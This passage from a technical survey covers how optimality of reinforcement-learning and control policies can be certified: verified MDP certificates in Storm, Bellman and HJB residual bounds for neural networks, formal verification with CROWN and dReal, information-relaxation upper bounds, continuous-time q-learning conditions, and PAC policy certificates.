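- Every other state of finite rank has such an action that can lead, with positive probability, to a state of lower rank.
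- Every state with x(s) > 0 has finite rank.

For x = 0.5, "go" qualifies and can lead to the goal, so the waiting state can have rank 1. For x = 0.9, only "wait" qualifies. It leads back to the same state, and a state cannot have a lower rank than itself, so the checker rejects the certificate.

The ranking function shows that some policy is equalizing. If the agent always takes an action that preserves x and can lower the rank, then it has some chance of reaching the goal from every state with positive x. Because there are finitely many states, the agent cannot stay in states with positive x forever without reaching the goal, so the expected leftover tends to zero. The checker confirms this by examining one state and its successors at a time, without analysing infinite paths.

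Equations for expected rewards have a further spurious solution. If a process earns 1 per step and stops with probability ½ after each step, its expected total reward x satisfies x = 1 + x/2. The correct solution is 2, but infinity also satisfies the equation. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues again use ranking functions to exclude it.

They added these certificates to Storm, a widely used program for analysing such models, and wrote a separate checker that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. Both check certificates in exact fractions. This matters because a rounding error in the last digit can reverse an inequality, even when the reported value is accurate enough for any practical purpose. The experiments compared exact policy iteration, which solves a system of linear equations for each successive policy, with versions of interval iteration. Some versions used directed rounding, and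 some used smoothing, which averages each new vector with the previous one:

| Method | Valid | Invalid | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| With directed rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| With smoothing (weight 0.9 on the old vector) | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| With directed rounding and smoothing (weight 0.05) | 338 | 44 | 65 |

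Exact policy iteration and the method in the last row together certified 396 of 447 instances, or 89%. Each had a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory, and each solved many instances that the other did not.

The benchmark counts are slightly inconsistent. The paper describes 366 instances from the standard set and 71 additional "models", or 437 in total. The published conference version repeats these numbers, but the results for each method add up to 447. Some of the additional models may supply more than one instance, though the paper does not state this. The original log files are in the accompanying archive, *Artifact* (2025).

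Producing a certificate usually took up to twice as long as an ordinary run for exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long for the version of interval iteration in the last row. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to about 10⁵ states and usually exceeded the time limit for those with more than 10⁷. The verified checker took a few seconds for models with up to 10⁵ states and usually less than 30 seconds for those with up to 10⁶. Much of that time was spent reading the input files.

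The figure of 396 relies on Storm's own check, which is not formally verified. Running the verified checker as well roughly doubled the total time of exact policy iteration and caused more runs to exceed the time or memory limit. The paper does not report how many instances passed the verified checker.

The code that constructs the Markov decision process from a description in a modelling language is also unverified, as is the code that writes and reads the files. If Storm translates the description incorrectly, the checker can correctly certify the answer to the wrong problem. Still, even before the experiments, the checks exposed bugs in the new code that the team was adding to Storm.

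### When the model is uncertain

All these certificates require known transition probabilities and rewards. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, ask whether a policy stays within a given loss of the optimum for every model in a set of plausible models. When the rewards and probabilities for each state and action can vary independently, finding a model in which the policy exceeds that loss is NP-hard, even for a fixed policy, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

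Checking that a fixed policy always earns at least a given amount is much easier than checking its loss, because a backward calculation can use the worst probabilities for each state separately. The loss is the difference between the optimum and the policy's value under the same model. The probabilities that minimize the policy's value may also lower the optimum, so subtracting the policy's worst-case value from the highest possible optimum can greatly overstate the loss.

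Song and Marrero therefore compute upper bounds on the loss, which can certify a policy but may reject some acceptable ones. They applied the method to treatments for high blood pressure, aiming to offer patients and doctors several options without losing more than 0.03 quality-adjusted years of life. They certified alternatives for 93.6% of 32 million US adults with more than one admissible treatment. When they built the lists of options without allowing for uncertainty in future blood pressure and cholesterol, the lists met the limit for only 0.2% of them.

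## Does a small error in the Bellman equation certify a neural network's policy?

A neural network's value estimate almost never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so a certificate has to allow for the remaining error, or residual. The bounds for discounted problems use the largest residual over all states and actions, but training usually reduces an average. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) defines the mean squared Bellman error in the standard way, as the squared residual averaged over the states and actions in a data set. In continuous time, the usual counterpart is the average squared residual of the HJB equation at randomly drawn points.

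### An untried action

Suppose there is one state, γ = 0.9, and the policy always takes an action with reward 1. The policy's value is 10, and w = 10 satisfies the equation for that action because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A second action, which the policy never takes, has reward 2, so the optimal value is 20. The residual at this untried action is 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 1. Dividing it by 1 − γ gives 10, which equals the optimality gap.

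No amount of data from this policy can reveal the gap. An average can hide it even when the data include the second action. If that action makes up one sample in 10,000, the mean squared residual is 0.0001 and its square root is 0.01, a hundredth of the largest residual.

An on-policy check therefore evaluates a policy but does not verify that it is optimal. Suppose that, for the value estimate w and some non-negative l and u, r + γE[w(next state)] is at least w − l for the policy's own actions and at most w + u for every action in every state. Then the policy's optimality gap is at most (l+u)/(1−γ), by the same reasoning as for the earlier residual bounds. In the example, l = 0 and u = 1. The policy and w may be separate networks. Running the policy gives information about l, but u also depends on actions and states that the policy avoids.

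### Bellman error and value error

Even for evaluating a fixed policy, a small residual is weak evidence that the value function is accurate. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, start from the fact that the residual at a state equals the value error there minus γ times the expected error at the next state, so errors with the same sign partly cancel. With γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a residual of 1 everywhere. A value function whose errors are randomly +1 or −1 has about the same average absolute residual. For this γ, the largest value error lies between 0.503 and 100 times the largest residual.

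Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose that all rewards are zero and the data contain only a step from one state to another. For any C, giving the first state the value C and the second C/γ makes the residual on the data zero, although the first value is wrong by C.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robot tasks, with a fully trained agent as the policy to be evaluated. They compared two training methods. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the network on both sides of the equation until they agree. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps a frozen copy of the network on the right side, fits the left side to it and then updates the copy. The data came from the policy itself or from noisier versions of it. At noise level 0.5, half the actions were random and the rest had added noise. The value errors below are fractions of the average true value:

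| Task and data | Residual minimisation: mean squared Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, on-policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, on-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On all 25 noisy data sets, residual minimisation reached a lower Bellman error and a higher value error than fitted Q-evaluation. The tasks were deterministic, so errors in estimating the residual from random transitions cannot explain the result. However, the two errors correlated strongly among networks trained with the same method and on-policy data. Bellman error can therefore be a reasonable training objective in that setting, even though it is a poor way to compare networks.

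Later work has extended the finding, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents it as current. Dividing the residual by the size of the values does not help either. In *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026), this relative error fell as the discount factor rose, while the reward per episode got worse. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) studies the Bellman optimality equation rather than policy evaluation. It proves that in some decision processes, a small residual averaged over the states and actions a policy visits does not guarantee a small value error in a stricter norm.

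### Training on the HJB equation

A physics-informed neural network is a network trained to satisfy a differential equation. Automatic differentiation supplies the derivatives, and the loss combines the average squared residual with the error in the final or boundary values. Training doesn't require solution data.

The average squared residual can be small even when the value function has a large error in a small region. For example, suppose an approximation equals the exact value function of a noisy problem with an n-dimensional state and quadratic effort costs, plus a smooth spike of height 1, width ε and duration ε². The spike changes the residual by an amount of order 1/ε² in a region with volume of order εⁿ⁺², so the average squared residual is of order εⁿ⁻². If n is at least 3, this average tends to zero with ε, while the largest error in the value function remains 1.

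Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, proved a stronger result for problems in which the cost of effort is a power of the action. They considered losses that average the p-th power of the residual, where p = 2 is the usual choice and large p approaches the maximum. For one such problem in n dimensions and any p up to n/4, some functions match the final values exactly and have an arbitrarily small loss but an arbitrarily large total error. A small squared loss therefore does not guarantee a small error in general from dimension 8 upwards. They also proved that, under some further conditions, a small loss guarantees a small error if p grows in proportion to the dimension.

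This led them to train the network to reduce the largest residual. At each step, their algorithm starts from random points, takes 20 gradient steps towards larger residuals and trains the network on the points it finds. On a problem with a known solution, this reduced the average relative error from 3.47% to 0.27% in 100 dimensions and from 6.74% to 0.95% in 250. Directly minimising a high power of the residual worked badly, giving an error of 53.55% for p = 8 in 100 dimensions. The theorem applies once the loss is small, but losses that use a high power of the residual are hard to minimise. Ordinary training gave errors of only a few per cent here, although the theorem allows arbitrarily large ones. The search finds large residuals but does not prove that no larger one exists.

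*Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains* (2026) qualifies the negative result by showing that average squared losses control the residual at every point if the candidate satisfies limits on its norm, which rule out arbitrarily thin spikes. The guarantee can still be weak in high dimensions. If the residual can change only at a bounded rate, a peak of height e has a base whose width is proportional to e. In d dimensions, the peak then adds at least a constant times e^(d+2) to the average square. Halving the guaranteed maximum in ten dimensions can therefore require reducing the average square by a factor of 4,096.

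Even in one dimension, a function with a kink can satisfy the HJB equation almost everywhere and still be wrong. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, trained networks on a problem without noise. Stated in terms of rewards, an agent moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and receives −|X| at the end. With time τ left, the true value is −max(|x| − τ, 0). The function τ − |x| has the right final value and satisfies the HJB equation everywhere except at x = 0, much like the sawtooth functions in the exit problem. But with half a unit of time left, it gives a value of 0.5 at the origin, although the reward is never positive.

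Kim and colleagues trained networks on the ordinary residual with three sampling schemes and three random seeds, and every network converged to this wrong function. The loss was 3 × 10⁻⁸, but the value error was 0.5. Their method of building the final condition into the network biases it toward this function, so the experiment does not show how often the failure occurs elsewhere.

Their remedy replaces derivatives with differences between values at points a distance h apart. The kink then produces a residual of order 1 within h of the origin. Uniform sampling still placed too few points there, and the error stayed between 0.41 and 0.49. It fell to between 0.070 and 0.096 when 30% of the samples lay within 3h of the origin. A version that chose new samples by the size of the residual located the kink without prior information about its position and reached an error of 0.044.

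*Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (2026) explains why minimising the squared loss for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which describes a game between two opposing agents, need not select the game's value function. *Viscosity-Informed Generative Actor-Critic for High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the residual with the largest violation of the viscosity inequalities, and generates the smooth test functions that touch the candidate value function.

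### Proving a bound over a whole region

A finite set of samples can bound the residual everywhere if the residual's maximum rate of change is known. Kim and colleagues state that the largest residual is at most the largest sampled residual plus the maximum rate of change times the largest distance from any point to its nearest sample. Suppose the rate is at most 1, the region is a cube with side length 1, and the amount added to the largest sampled residual must not exceed 0.01. A regular grid then needs 50 points in one dimension, about 5,000 in two and about 10²² in ten.

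Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that must contain it, so it needs no separate bound on the rate of change. For example, let the residual be x − x² for x between 0 and 1. Both x and x² lie in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 1]. These bounds are valid but loose, since the true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the range of x in two lowers the upper bound to 0.75, and splitting it in four lowers it to 0.5. A neural network and its derivatives are also compositions of simple operations, so a program can bound their residual in the same way. Directed rounding keeps the bounds valid, as it does in verified interval iteration.

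Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on x − x² because it bounds the two terms separately, even though both depend on the same x. Linear bounds keep this dependence. The line x − 0.25 never lies above x², so x − x² ≤ 0.25, and this bound is exact without splitting the interval. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes CROWN, a method that computes such upper and lower linear bounds for a whole network over a box of inputs.

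*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines these bounds with branch and bound. The program bounds the residual over a box, discards the box if the bound is good enough and splits it otherwise. It processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

Another approach is to give a satisfiability solver a formula that is true at any point where the residual exceeds the limit. The solver either finds such a point or proves that none exists. dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so the residual may not actually exceed the limit at a point it returns, but its proof that no such point exists is valid.

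This kind of check rejects the wrong solution in the problem with final reward −|X|. A smooth network can only approximate the kink of τ − |x|, so the network's slope must pass through zero near the origin. The residual there has a magnitude of about 1. Multiplying it by the half unit of time gives 0.5, which is the value error in the experiment.

### What researchers have certified so far

Much of this work concerns reachability in continuous time. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) treat reachability as a control problem without noise. If the network misses the final condition by at most ε₁ and its residual is at most ε₂, its value is within ε₁ + ε₂(T−t) of the true value. They alternate between training the network and trying to prove these bounds with the solver dReal. When dReal finds a counterexample, they train the network further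 near that point.

The example has two state variables, position and velocity, and the control sets the acceleration. The network has one layer of 16 neurons. dReal certified an error bound of 0.30 in 1,367 seconds and found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds. After the network was trained further, dReal certified 0.27, and then 0.243 in a further 5,537 seconds. Training could not reach the next target of 0.2187. The function that defines the initial set is −0.5 at its centre and 0 at its edge, so an error of 0.243 is nearly half of that range.

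Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, obtains a much tighter bound and applies it to the policy as well as the value. The agent must bring a system to rest at the origin, with penalties for distance and effort and no discounting. Liu requires the residual at each state to be at most a fraction ε of the penalty for being there, because even a small constant residual could accumulate forever. Under this condition, the policy derived from the network loses at most 2ε/(1−ε) times the size of the optimal value.

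The example is an inverted pendulum with two state variables. For a network with 400 hidden units, alpha-beta-CROWN proved ε = 0.00022 in 132 seconds, so the policy is within 0.044% of the optimum. The check also covers untried actions, because the residual contains the maximum over all actions. Effort costs are quadratic, so a formula gives the best action at each state.

The proof also covers policies that leave the region where the program checked the residual. An admissible policy must eventually reach the origin, so its path must re-enter the region and stay there. After the path last crosses back into the level set through the starting state, the residual bound applies, and this final part of the path alone incurs nearly the whole penalty that w predicts. Rewards are never positive, so the earlier part cannot raise the total.

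With noise, the state can leave any bounded region by chance. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) handles this by requiring its lower function to be at most 0 and its upper function to be at least 1 at the edge of the region. The value is a probability, so the true value lies between them there. In the one-dimensional example, an agent tries to keep the state out of [−0.5, 0.5] at time 1 while an opponent tries to push it in. The proof shows that the opponent can ensure at least a 50% chance of success from every start within 0.546 of the origin, and cannot do so from distances between 1.332 and 2.258.

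Elsewhere the lower and upper bounds on the probability are far apart. At a distance of 2.5, they differ by 0.834. The allowance for the residual accounts for only 0.2 of this gap. Most of the rest comes from smoothing the target's edge and from the conditions at the region's boundary, so better training alone would not help much.

| Certified example | State | Function | Proved bound | Cost of the proof |
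|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues | 2 variables and time, no noise | 16 neurons | Value error at most 0.243 | 5,537 seconds for the last proof |
| Liu | 2 variables, no noise | 400 hidden units | Policy's loss at most 0.044% | 132 seconds |
| Gim and colleagues | 1 variable and time, with noise | Two networks of 3,297 parameters | Residual at most 0.1 in the harmful direction | 441,487 boxes |
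| Kim and colleagues | 1 variable and time, finite differences | 25 parameters | Value error at most 0.000069 | Not reported |

All four examples have at most two state variables. The computation needed for grid methods grows quickly because the number of grid points increases exponentially with the number of variables. Networks avoid storing the grid, but as *ConDR* (2026) notes, they recover the exact value function only as the residual vanishes over the whole domain. Proving that the residual is small everywhere can again require exponentially many boxes. Larger networks also take longer to verify. In Liu's example, going from 100 to 800 hidden units reduced ε from 0.0013 to 0.00014 but increased the verification time from 27 to 654 seconds.

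Training can handle much larger problems than certification can. Kim and colleagues trained a network on a problem with 1,024 state variables and measured relative errors below 0.1%. They could measure the error because they had built the problem around a known solution. The network's structure also matched the problem's local interactions. Gim and colleagues trained networks for problems with three, four and ten state variables but did not certify them. For the ten-variable model of a quadrotor, the error on the states they compared was 1.15% when they concentrated training samples where the probability changes quickly, and 99.6% when they sampled uniformly with the same network and nominal budget.

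For higher-dimensional reachability problems, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) offers a probabilistic error bound instead of a proof over every state.

These proofs also assume that the equations of motion are known. If the real pendulum has more friction than the model, the bound of 0.044% applies only to the model. Kim and colleagues include a term for errors in a model learned from data, but calculating it requires the largest model error over all relevant states and actions, which they estimated on a finite grid in their experiments.

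## Can optimality be certified from simulation or data alone?

Running a policy many times gives a lower bound on the value function V*. If the policy earns at least 9 on average, with 95% confidence, then V* is at least 9 with the same confidence. Showing that the policy is nearly optimal also requires an upper bound on what any policy could earn. If that bound is 9.4, the optimality gap is at most 0.4, again with 95% confidence.

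Exact methods get this upper bound from the HJB or Bellman inequality. Sampling can also produce one, but it needs either a simulator that can replay the same random events under different actions or data that cover the actions a better policy would take.

### Upper bounds from foresight

Suppose someone guesses a fair coin toss and receives 1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Either guess earns 0.5 on average. A person who could see the result first would always earn 1, so 1 is an upper bound on what an ordinary guesser can earn on average, but a loose one.

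A penalty that subtracts 0.5 from the payoff for a correct guess and adds 0.5 for a wrong one removes the advantage of foresight. For an ordinary guesser, the penalty averages zero, so it does not change the value of the game. A person with foresight gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by guessing correctly and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 by deliberately guessing wrong, so the upper bound is exactly 0.5.

The same argument works in any control problem. Let z be a penalty whose mean is zero under every admissible policy. For any such policy π,

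J(π) = E[ reward − z ] ≤ E[ max (reward − z) ],

where the maximum is over all sequences of actions, with the future noise already known. The right side does not depend on π, so it is an upper bound on V*. To estimate it, one simulates many noise sequences, finds the best actions in hindsight for each, and averages the results.

Rogers (2002) and Haugh and Kogan (2004) developed this method for American options, which the holder can exercise at any time before they expire. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) extended it to general control problems under the name "information relaxation".

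Any penalty with mean zero gives a valid bound, but the bound is loose if the penalty is poorly chosen. In the coin example, multiplying the penalty by 0.8 gives a bound of 0.6, and doubling it gives a bound of 1, because the person with foresight then does best by guessing wrong.

A candidate w supplies a natural penalty. In a discounted Markov decision process, the agent pays at each step the discounted difference between w at the next state and the expected value of w there, which is a charge for good luck. If w is bounded, the agent's total after these charges is exactly

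w(x) − Σ γⁿ δ(Xₙ,aₙ), with δ(x,a) = w(x) − r(x,a) − γ Σ P(y|x,a) w(y).

If w = V*, then δ is the shortfall from the gap identity and is never negative. The agent does best by keeping δ at zero, so the bound equals V*(x) on every simulated path. If w is only approximate, δ is negative for some states and actions, and an agent with foresight can exploit them. When −δ never exceeds u, the bound is at most w(x) + u/(1−γ). It is therefore at least as good as the bound from the largest residual, and usually better, because the largest residual is available at every step on only a few paths.

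The worked example for the verification theorem shows what an imperfect w can achieve. There dX = a dt + dW with X(0) = 1, and the reward is −∫a² dt − X(1)². The best attainable value is −1.193, or −1 with foresight and no penalty. In continuous time, the penalty is ∫ ∂ₓw dW. Take the incorrect candidate w = −x², whose policy is a = −X. By Itô's formula, X(1)² = 2 + 2∫aX dt + 2∫X dW, so the reward minus the penalty is −2 − ∫(a² + 2aX) dt. An agent that knows the whole noise path can raise this to

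−1 + ∫W² dt − ½(1 − ∫W dt)².

The expected value is −1 + 1/2 − 2/3 = −7/6, or about −1.167. The policy a = −X earns −1.284. Someone who did not know V* could therefore certify that this policy is within 0.117 of the optimum, compared with a true gap of 0.091.

The maximum in hindsight is taken over every sequence of actions, including those that no tested policy takes. In the variant with a reward of 1,000 for finishing above 10, any valid upper bound must therefore be at least about 850, which is what a constant push of 12 achieves.

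In large problems, the main obstacle is computing this maximum. The holder of an option with 50 exercise dates has about 50 choices to compare on each path, while an agent with ten actions at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ sequences. Dynamic programming shortens the search when the agent can reach only a few states, but with a high-dimensional state, finding the best plan for a known future can be intractable. Each path still needs the true maximum or a proven upper bound on it, because the average over plans that are merely good may lie below V*.

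Computing the penalty also requires the expected value of w after every action the search considers, which takes a known model or further simulation at each step. If a neural network estimates this expectation with a systematic error, the penalty no longer has mean zero and the bound may be invalid. The method cannot be used with hospital records alone, because each patient received one course of treatment and nobody can replay the same illness with a different one.

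### The martingale condition

In reinforcement learning, formulas for the drift b and the noise size s are often unavailable. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (Jia and Zhou, 2023) gives conditions that identify the optimal value function from observed states, actions and rewards.

Their policies are random, with density π(a|t,x) for the action a. An entropy bonus encourages exploration by changing the reward rate from f to f − θ log π(a|t,x), where θ > 0 is the temperature. In this subsection, V* is the best attainable value including that bonus.

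In discrete time, Q-learning estimates the expected reward from taking an action for one step and then following a given policy. This does not carry over directly to continuous time. Holding an action for a short time h changes the total reward only by an amount of order h, so as h shrinks, all actions appear equally good. Jia and Zhou therefore divide the difference by h. If Q_h(t,x,a) is the expected reward from holding a for time h and then following π, and J is the value of π, the q-function is

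q(t,x,a) = lim (Q_h(t,x,a) − J(t,x))/h = ∂ₜJ + f(x,a) + LᵃJ.

This version omits discounting. Now take a candidate value function w and a candidate q-function q̂, and define

N(u) = w(u,X(u)) + ∫ₜᵘ ( f(X,a) − q̂(r,X,a) ) dr.

This is the process M from the verification theorem with the integral of q̂ subtracted. Suppose that q̂ is continuous and that:

1. w is smooth, grows at most polynomially and satisfies w(T,x) = g(x).
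2. ∫ exp(q̂(t,x,a)/θ) da = 1 at every time and state.
3. N is a martingale from every starting time and state, for data from one admissible policy.

Then w = V*, q̂ is the optimal q-function, and the optimal policy has density exp(q̂/θ). The behaviour policy, which generates the data, need not be optimal, but to be admissible here it must give every action positive density.

Condition 3 does not by itself restrict w. For any smooth w with moderate growth, one can set q̂ = ∂ₜw + f + Lᵃw, which cancels the trend and makes N a martingale. Condition 2 turns this into a statement about optimality. With the entropy bonus, the HJB equation becomes

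∂ₜw + θ log ∫ exp( (f + Lᵃw)/θ ) da = 0,

and dividing by θ and exponentiating gives condition 2. Jia and Zhou note that without this normalisation or the correct final value, a pair that passes the martingale condition solves a problem with different rewards. *Continuous-time q-Learning for Finite-Horizon Portfolio Choice with Optimal Stopping in Jump-Diffusion Markets* (2026) repeats the warning for policy evaluation in markets where prices can jump.

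In the worked example, the optimal q-function is the negative of the shortfall, −(a + x/(2−t))², minus a constant. The optimal random policy is a normal distribution centered on the best action with variance θ/2, and this randomness lowers the original reward by θ/2. The incorrect candidate w = −x² gives q̂ = −(a+x)² + x² − 1. This pair satisfies the martingale condition, but the integral in condition 2 varies with x, so it cannot equal 1 everywhere.

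#### Why one behaviour policy is enough

The original theorem assumed that the agent draws an independent random action at every instant. *Erratum to "q-Learning in Continuous Time"* acknowledges that the resulting path of actions is in general too irregular for integrals such as ∫ b(X,a) dt to make sense. In the corrected version, the agent draws actions at finitely many times and holds each one until the next draw. N must be a martingale for every starting point and every such grid of times. The algorithms and experiments did not need to change because they already drew actions at discrete times.

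The corrected proof shows where coverage enters. Let D = ∂ₜw + f + Lᵃw − q̂. By Itô's formula, the drift part of N is the integral of D along the path. If N is a martingale, so is this integral. A continuous martingale with no noise term is constant, so the integral stays at its initial value, zero.

Suppose that D were positive at some time t, state x and action a. By continuity, it would also be positive nearby. If the system starts from state x at time t, the behaviour policy sometimes draws an action close to a, because it has positive density there, and holds it while the state is still close to x. The integral would then rise, which is a contradiction. The same argument excludes negative values, so D is zero for every action in every state, including actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes. The argument fails in the earlier example, where the behaviour policy never tries one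 of the actions.

*Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Ouyang and Zhang, 2025) shows that as the sampling grid becomes finer, the distribution of the state process approaches that of a process whose drift and noise are averages over the policy's actions. On a fixed grid, the martingale condition is exact, but the sampled policy's expected reward may differ from its theoretical value.

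#### Values without second derivatives

Jia and Zhou's theorem requires w to be smooth. Asero, Bandini and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time q-Learning with Nonsmooth Value Functions*, remove this condition for problems in which the action affects only the drift. There, the time derivative and second derivative cancel from the q-function, leaving only the slope of the value function multiplied by the size of the noise. They replace this product with the coefficient of the noise in a backward stochastic differential equation, which works back from the final reward to the present, because that coefficient exists even where the value function has no slope.

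In their example, the state follows dX = a dt + dW, with actions a between −1 and 1. The agent earns 1 per unit of time while the state is in a target interval, minus a²/2 for effort. Under a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, the second derivative of the value function jumps by 2 at each end of the interval. The original theorem therefore excludes this value function as a candidate, but the q-function is still continuous.

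Asero and colleagues also prove the upper-bound half of verification. They show that the solution of a second backward equation is at least as large as the value of every admissible policy, and equals the optimal value if the policy derived from it is admissible. The result requires that the noise act in every direction and that the action shift the drift by no more than a bounded multiple of the noise size. The limit on drift excludes the worked example above, where the agent can push arbitrarily hard. The results concern exact solutions, so they do not show that a learning algorithm will find one.

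### What a finite data set can test

To test the martingale condition, one chooses a process ξ that depends only on the past and checks whether E[∫ ξ dN] = 0. Each ξ tests one way of predicting the future change in N. *Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection* (Xie, 2025) states that N is a martingale only if the expectation is zero for every suitable ξ. If the average in the data differs from zero by more than sampling error can explain, the candidate is wrong. But a candidate that passes any finite number of tests still has infinitely many left to pass. Jia and Zhou typically use two test functions in their algorithms, the gradients of the two trained functions with respect to their parameters, and stress that these two cannot guarantee the condition.

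The data may also miss the states where the candidate is wrong. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering those states, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 runs will all miss them.

Giving every action positive density does not solve this problem. Suppose the agent in the worked example samples its actions from the optimal random policy at very short intervals. The random parts of the actions almost cancel over time, so the state moves much as it would without them. Although the agent can push with any strength at any moment, its chance of finishing above 10 remains about one in 10⁴⁰. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring the martingale condition to hold from every starting state. No finite data set can confirm that without further assumptions.

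The tests also do not measure the optimality gap. Xie trained a portfolio policy by this method and obtained 1.4365 on an objective that rewards average wealth and penalises the variance of wealth, compared with 1.4532 for the best policy. Xie could calculate the gap because this example has a formula for the optimum.

### Certificates for learned policies

Finite data can support the weaker claim that, with a stated level of confidence, the optimality gap is at most ε. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) reviews such results, including the policy certificates that Dann and colleagues introduced in 2019, which bound the current policy's gap in each episode of learning.

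Such a certificate is the difference between an upper bound on V* and a lower bound on the current policy's value. The upper bound comes from optimistic assumptions about every rarely tried action, and the lower bound comes from pessimistic assumptions about the current policy.

For example, suppose that an agent makes a single choice between actions A and B, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In 10,000 trials, A earned 0.6 on average. A standard inequality for averages then gives a lower bound of 0.586 on its true mean. Together with the upper bounds for B below, this holds with at least 95% confidence:

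| Trials of B | Average reward of B | Upper bound for B | Certified gap of always choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 0.414 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.636 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.543 | 0 |

Without trials of B, even unlimited data on A could not reduce the certified gap below 0.4. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is below the loss one is willing to accept.

#### Using a known solution

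Simulation can certify a trained policy much more directly when someone has already solved the control problem. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to imitate optimal controllers for noise-free linear systems with quadratic costs. For these systems, an action that differs from the best one by e has a shortfall of We², where W is a known constant (or a matrix, if there are several controls). By the gap identity, the shortfalls along a run add up to the loss relative to the optimum, provided that the optimal controller takes over at the end.

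They tested 28 simulated systems, including robot arms, a vehicle suspension and a Segway. For each system, they set a threshold equal to the largest relative loss in 200 runs, then counted how often the loss exceeded it in 1,000 new runs. If it never did, the probability of exceeding the threshold is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. This upper limit was no higher than 3.1% for any system. The threshold was below 1% of the optimal cost for nine systems and below 10% for twenty. For the inverted pendulum it was about 1,100%, although the loss was at most 4.4% in half of the runs.

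The exact solution supplies both W and the best action at every state, so this certificate covers all competing policies. Without a solution, one cannot measure e. The certificate is limited to 500 steps and to systems and starting states drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

#### Certifying the level of reward

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same binomial calculation to bound the probability that a policy fails. For example, 299 test episodes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. A policy that rarely fails can still perform much worse than the optimal one.

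In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) studied simulated tasks in which an agent sees early cues and must later choose an action whose success depends on hidden events that the cues predict. A free reward signal is unreliable, but the learner can pay to check the true outcome. Wang applied eight training methods to ten random versions of each of seven tasks, for 560 runs in total. After each run, Wang used 2,000 checked episodes to compute a 95% lower bound on the policy's value. The true value was at or above this bound in 551 runs, or 98%.

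Yet in the four tasks with several hidden events and no navigation, seven of the eight methods failed to use the cues, and their policies earned about 0.25 to 0.32 less than the best policy. A correct lower bound on such a policy's value may not show that loss.

In a separate part of the study, Wang did certify optimality gaps. Two algorithms issued 3,800 certificates on 2,200 random problems, and every certificate was correct. The algorithms were given the form of the problem in advance, with the outcome depending on the cues through a product of a few noisy signals, and they collected data until they had identified the relevant cues. Because this form was known, they could bound how well other policies could perform.

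### How much data a certificate needs

Distinguishing a coin that lands heads half the time from one that does so with probability 0.5 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. Similar comparisons arise for every action in every state. According to Steier, finding a policy within ε of the optimum in a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode takes on the order of

S·A·H³/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This is both sufficient for the best algorithms and necessary in the worst case. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives about 10 billion episodes for a gap of 1, which is 1% of the highest possible total. Knowing more about the structure of a problem can reduce the requirement greatly. If the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, there is an algorithm that needs on the order of d³H⁴/ε² episodes,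 whatever the number of states.

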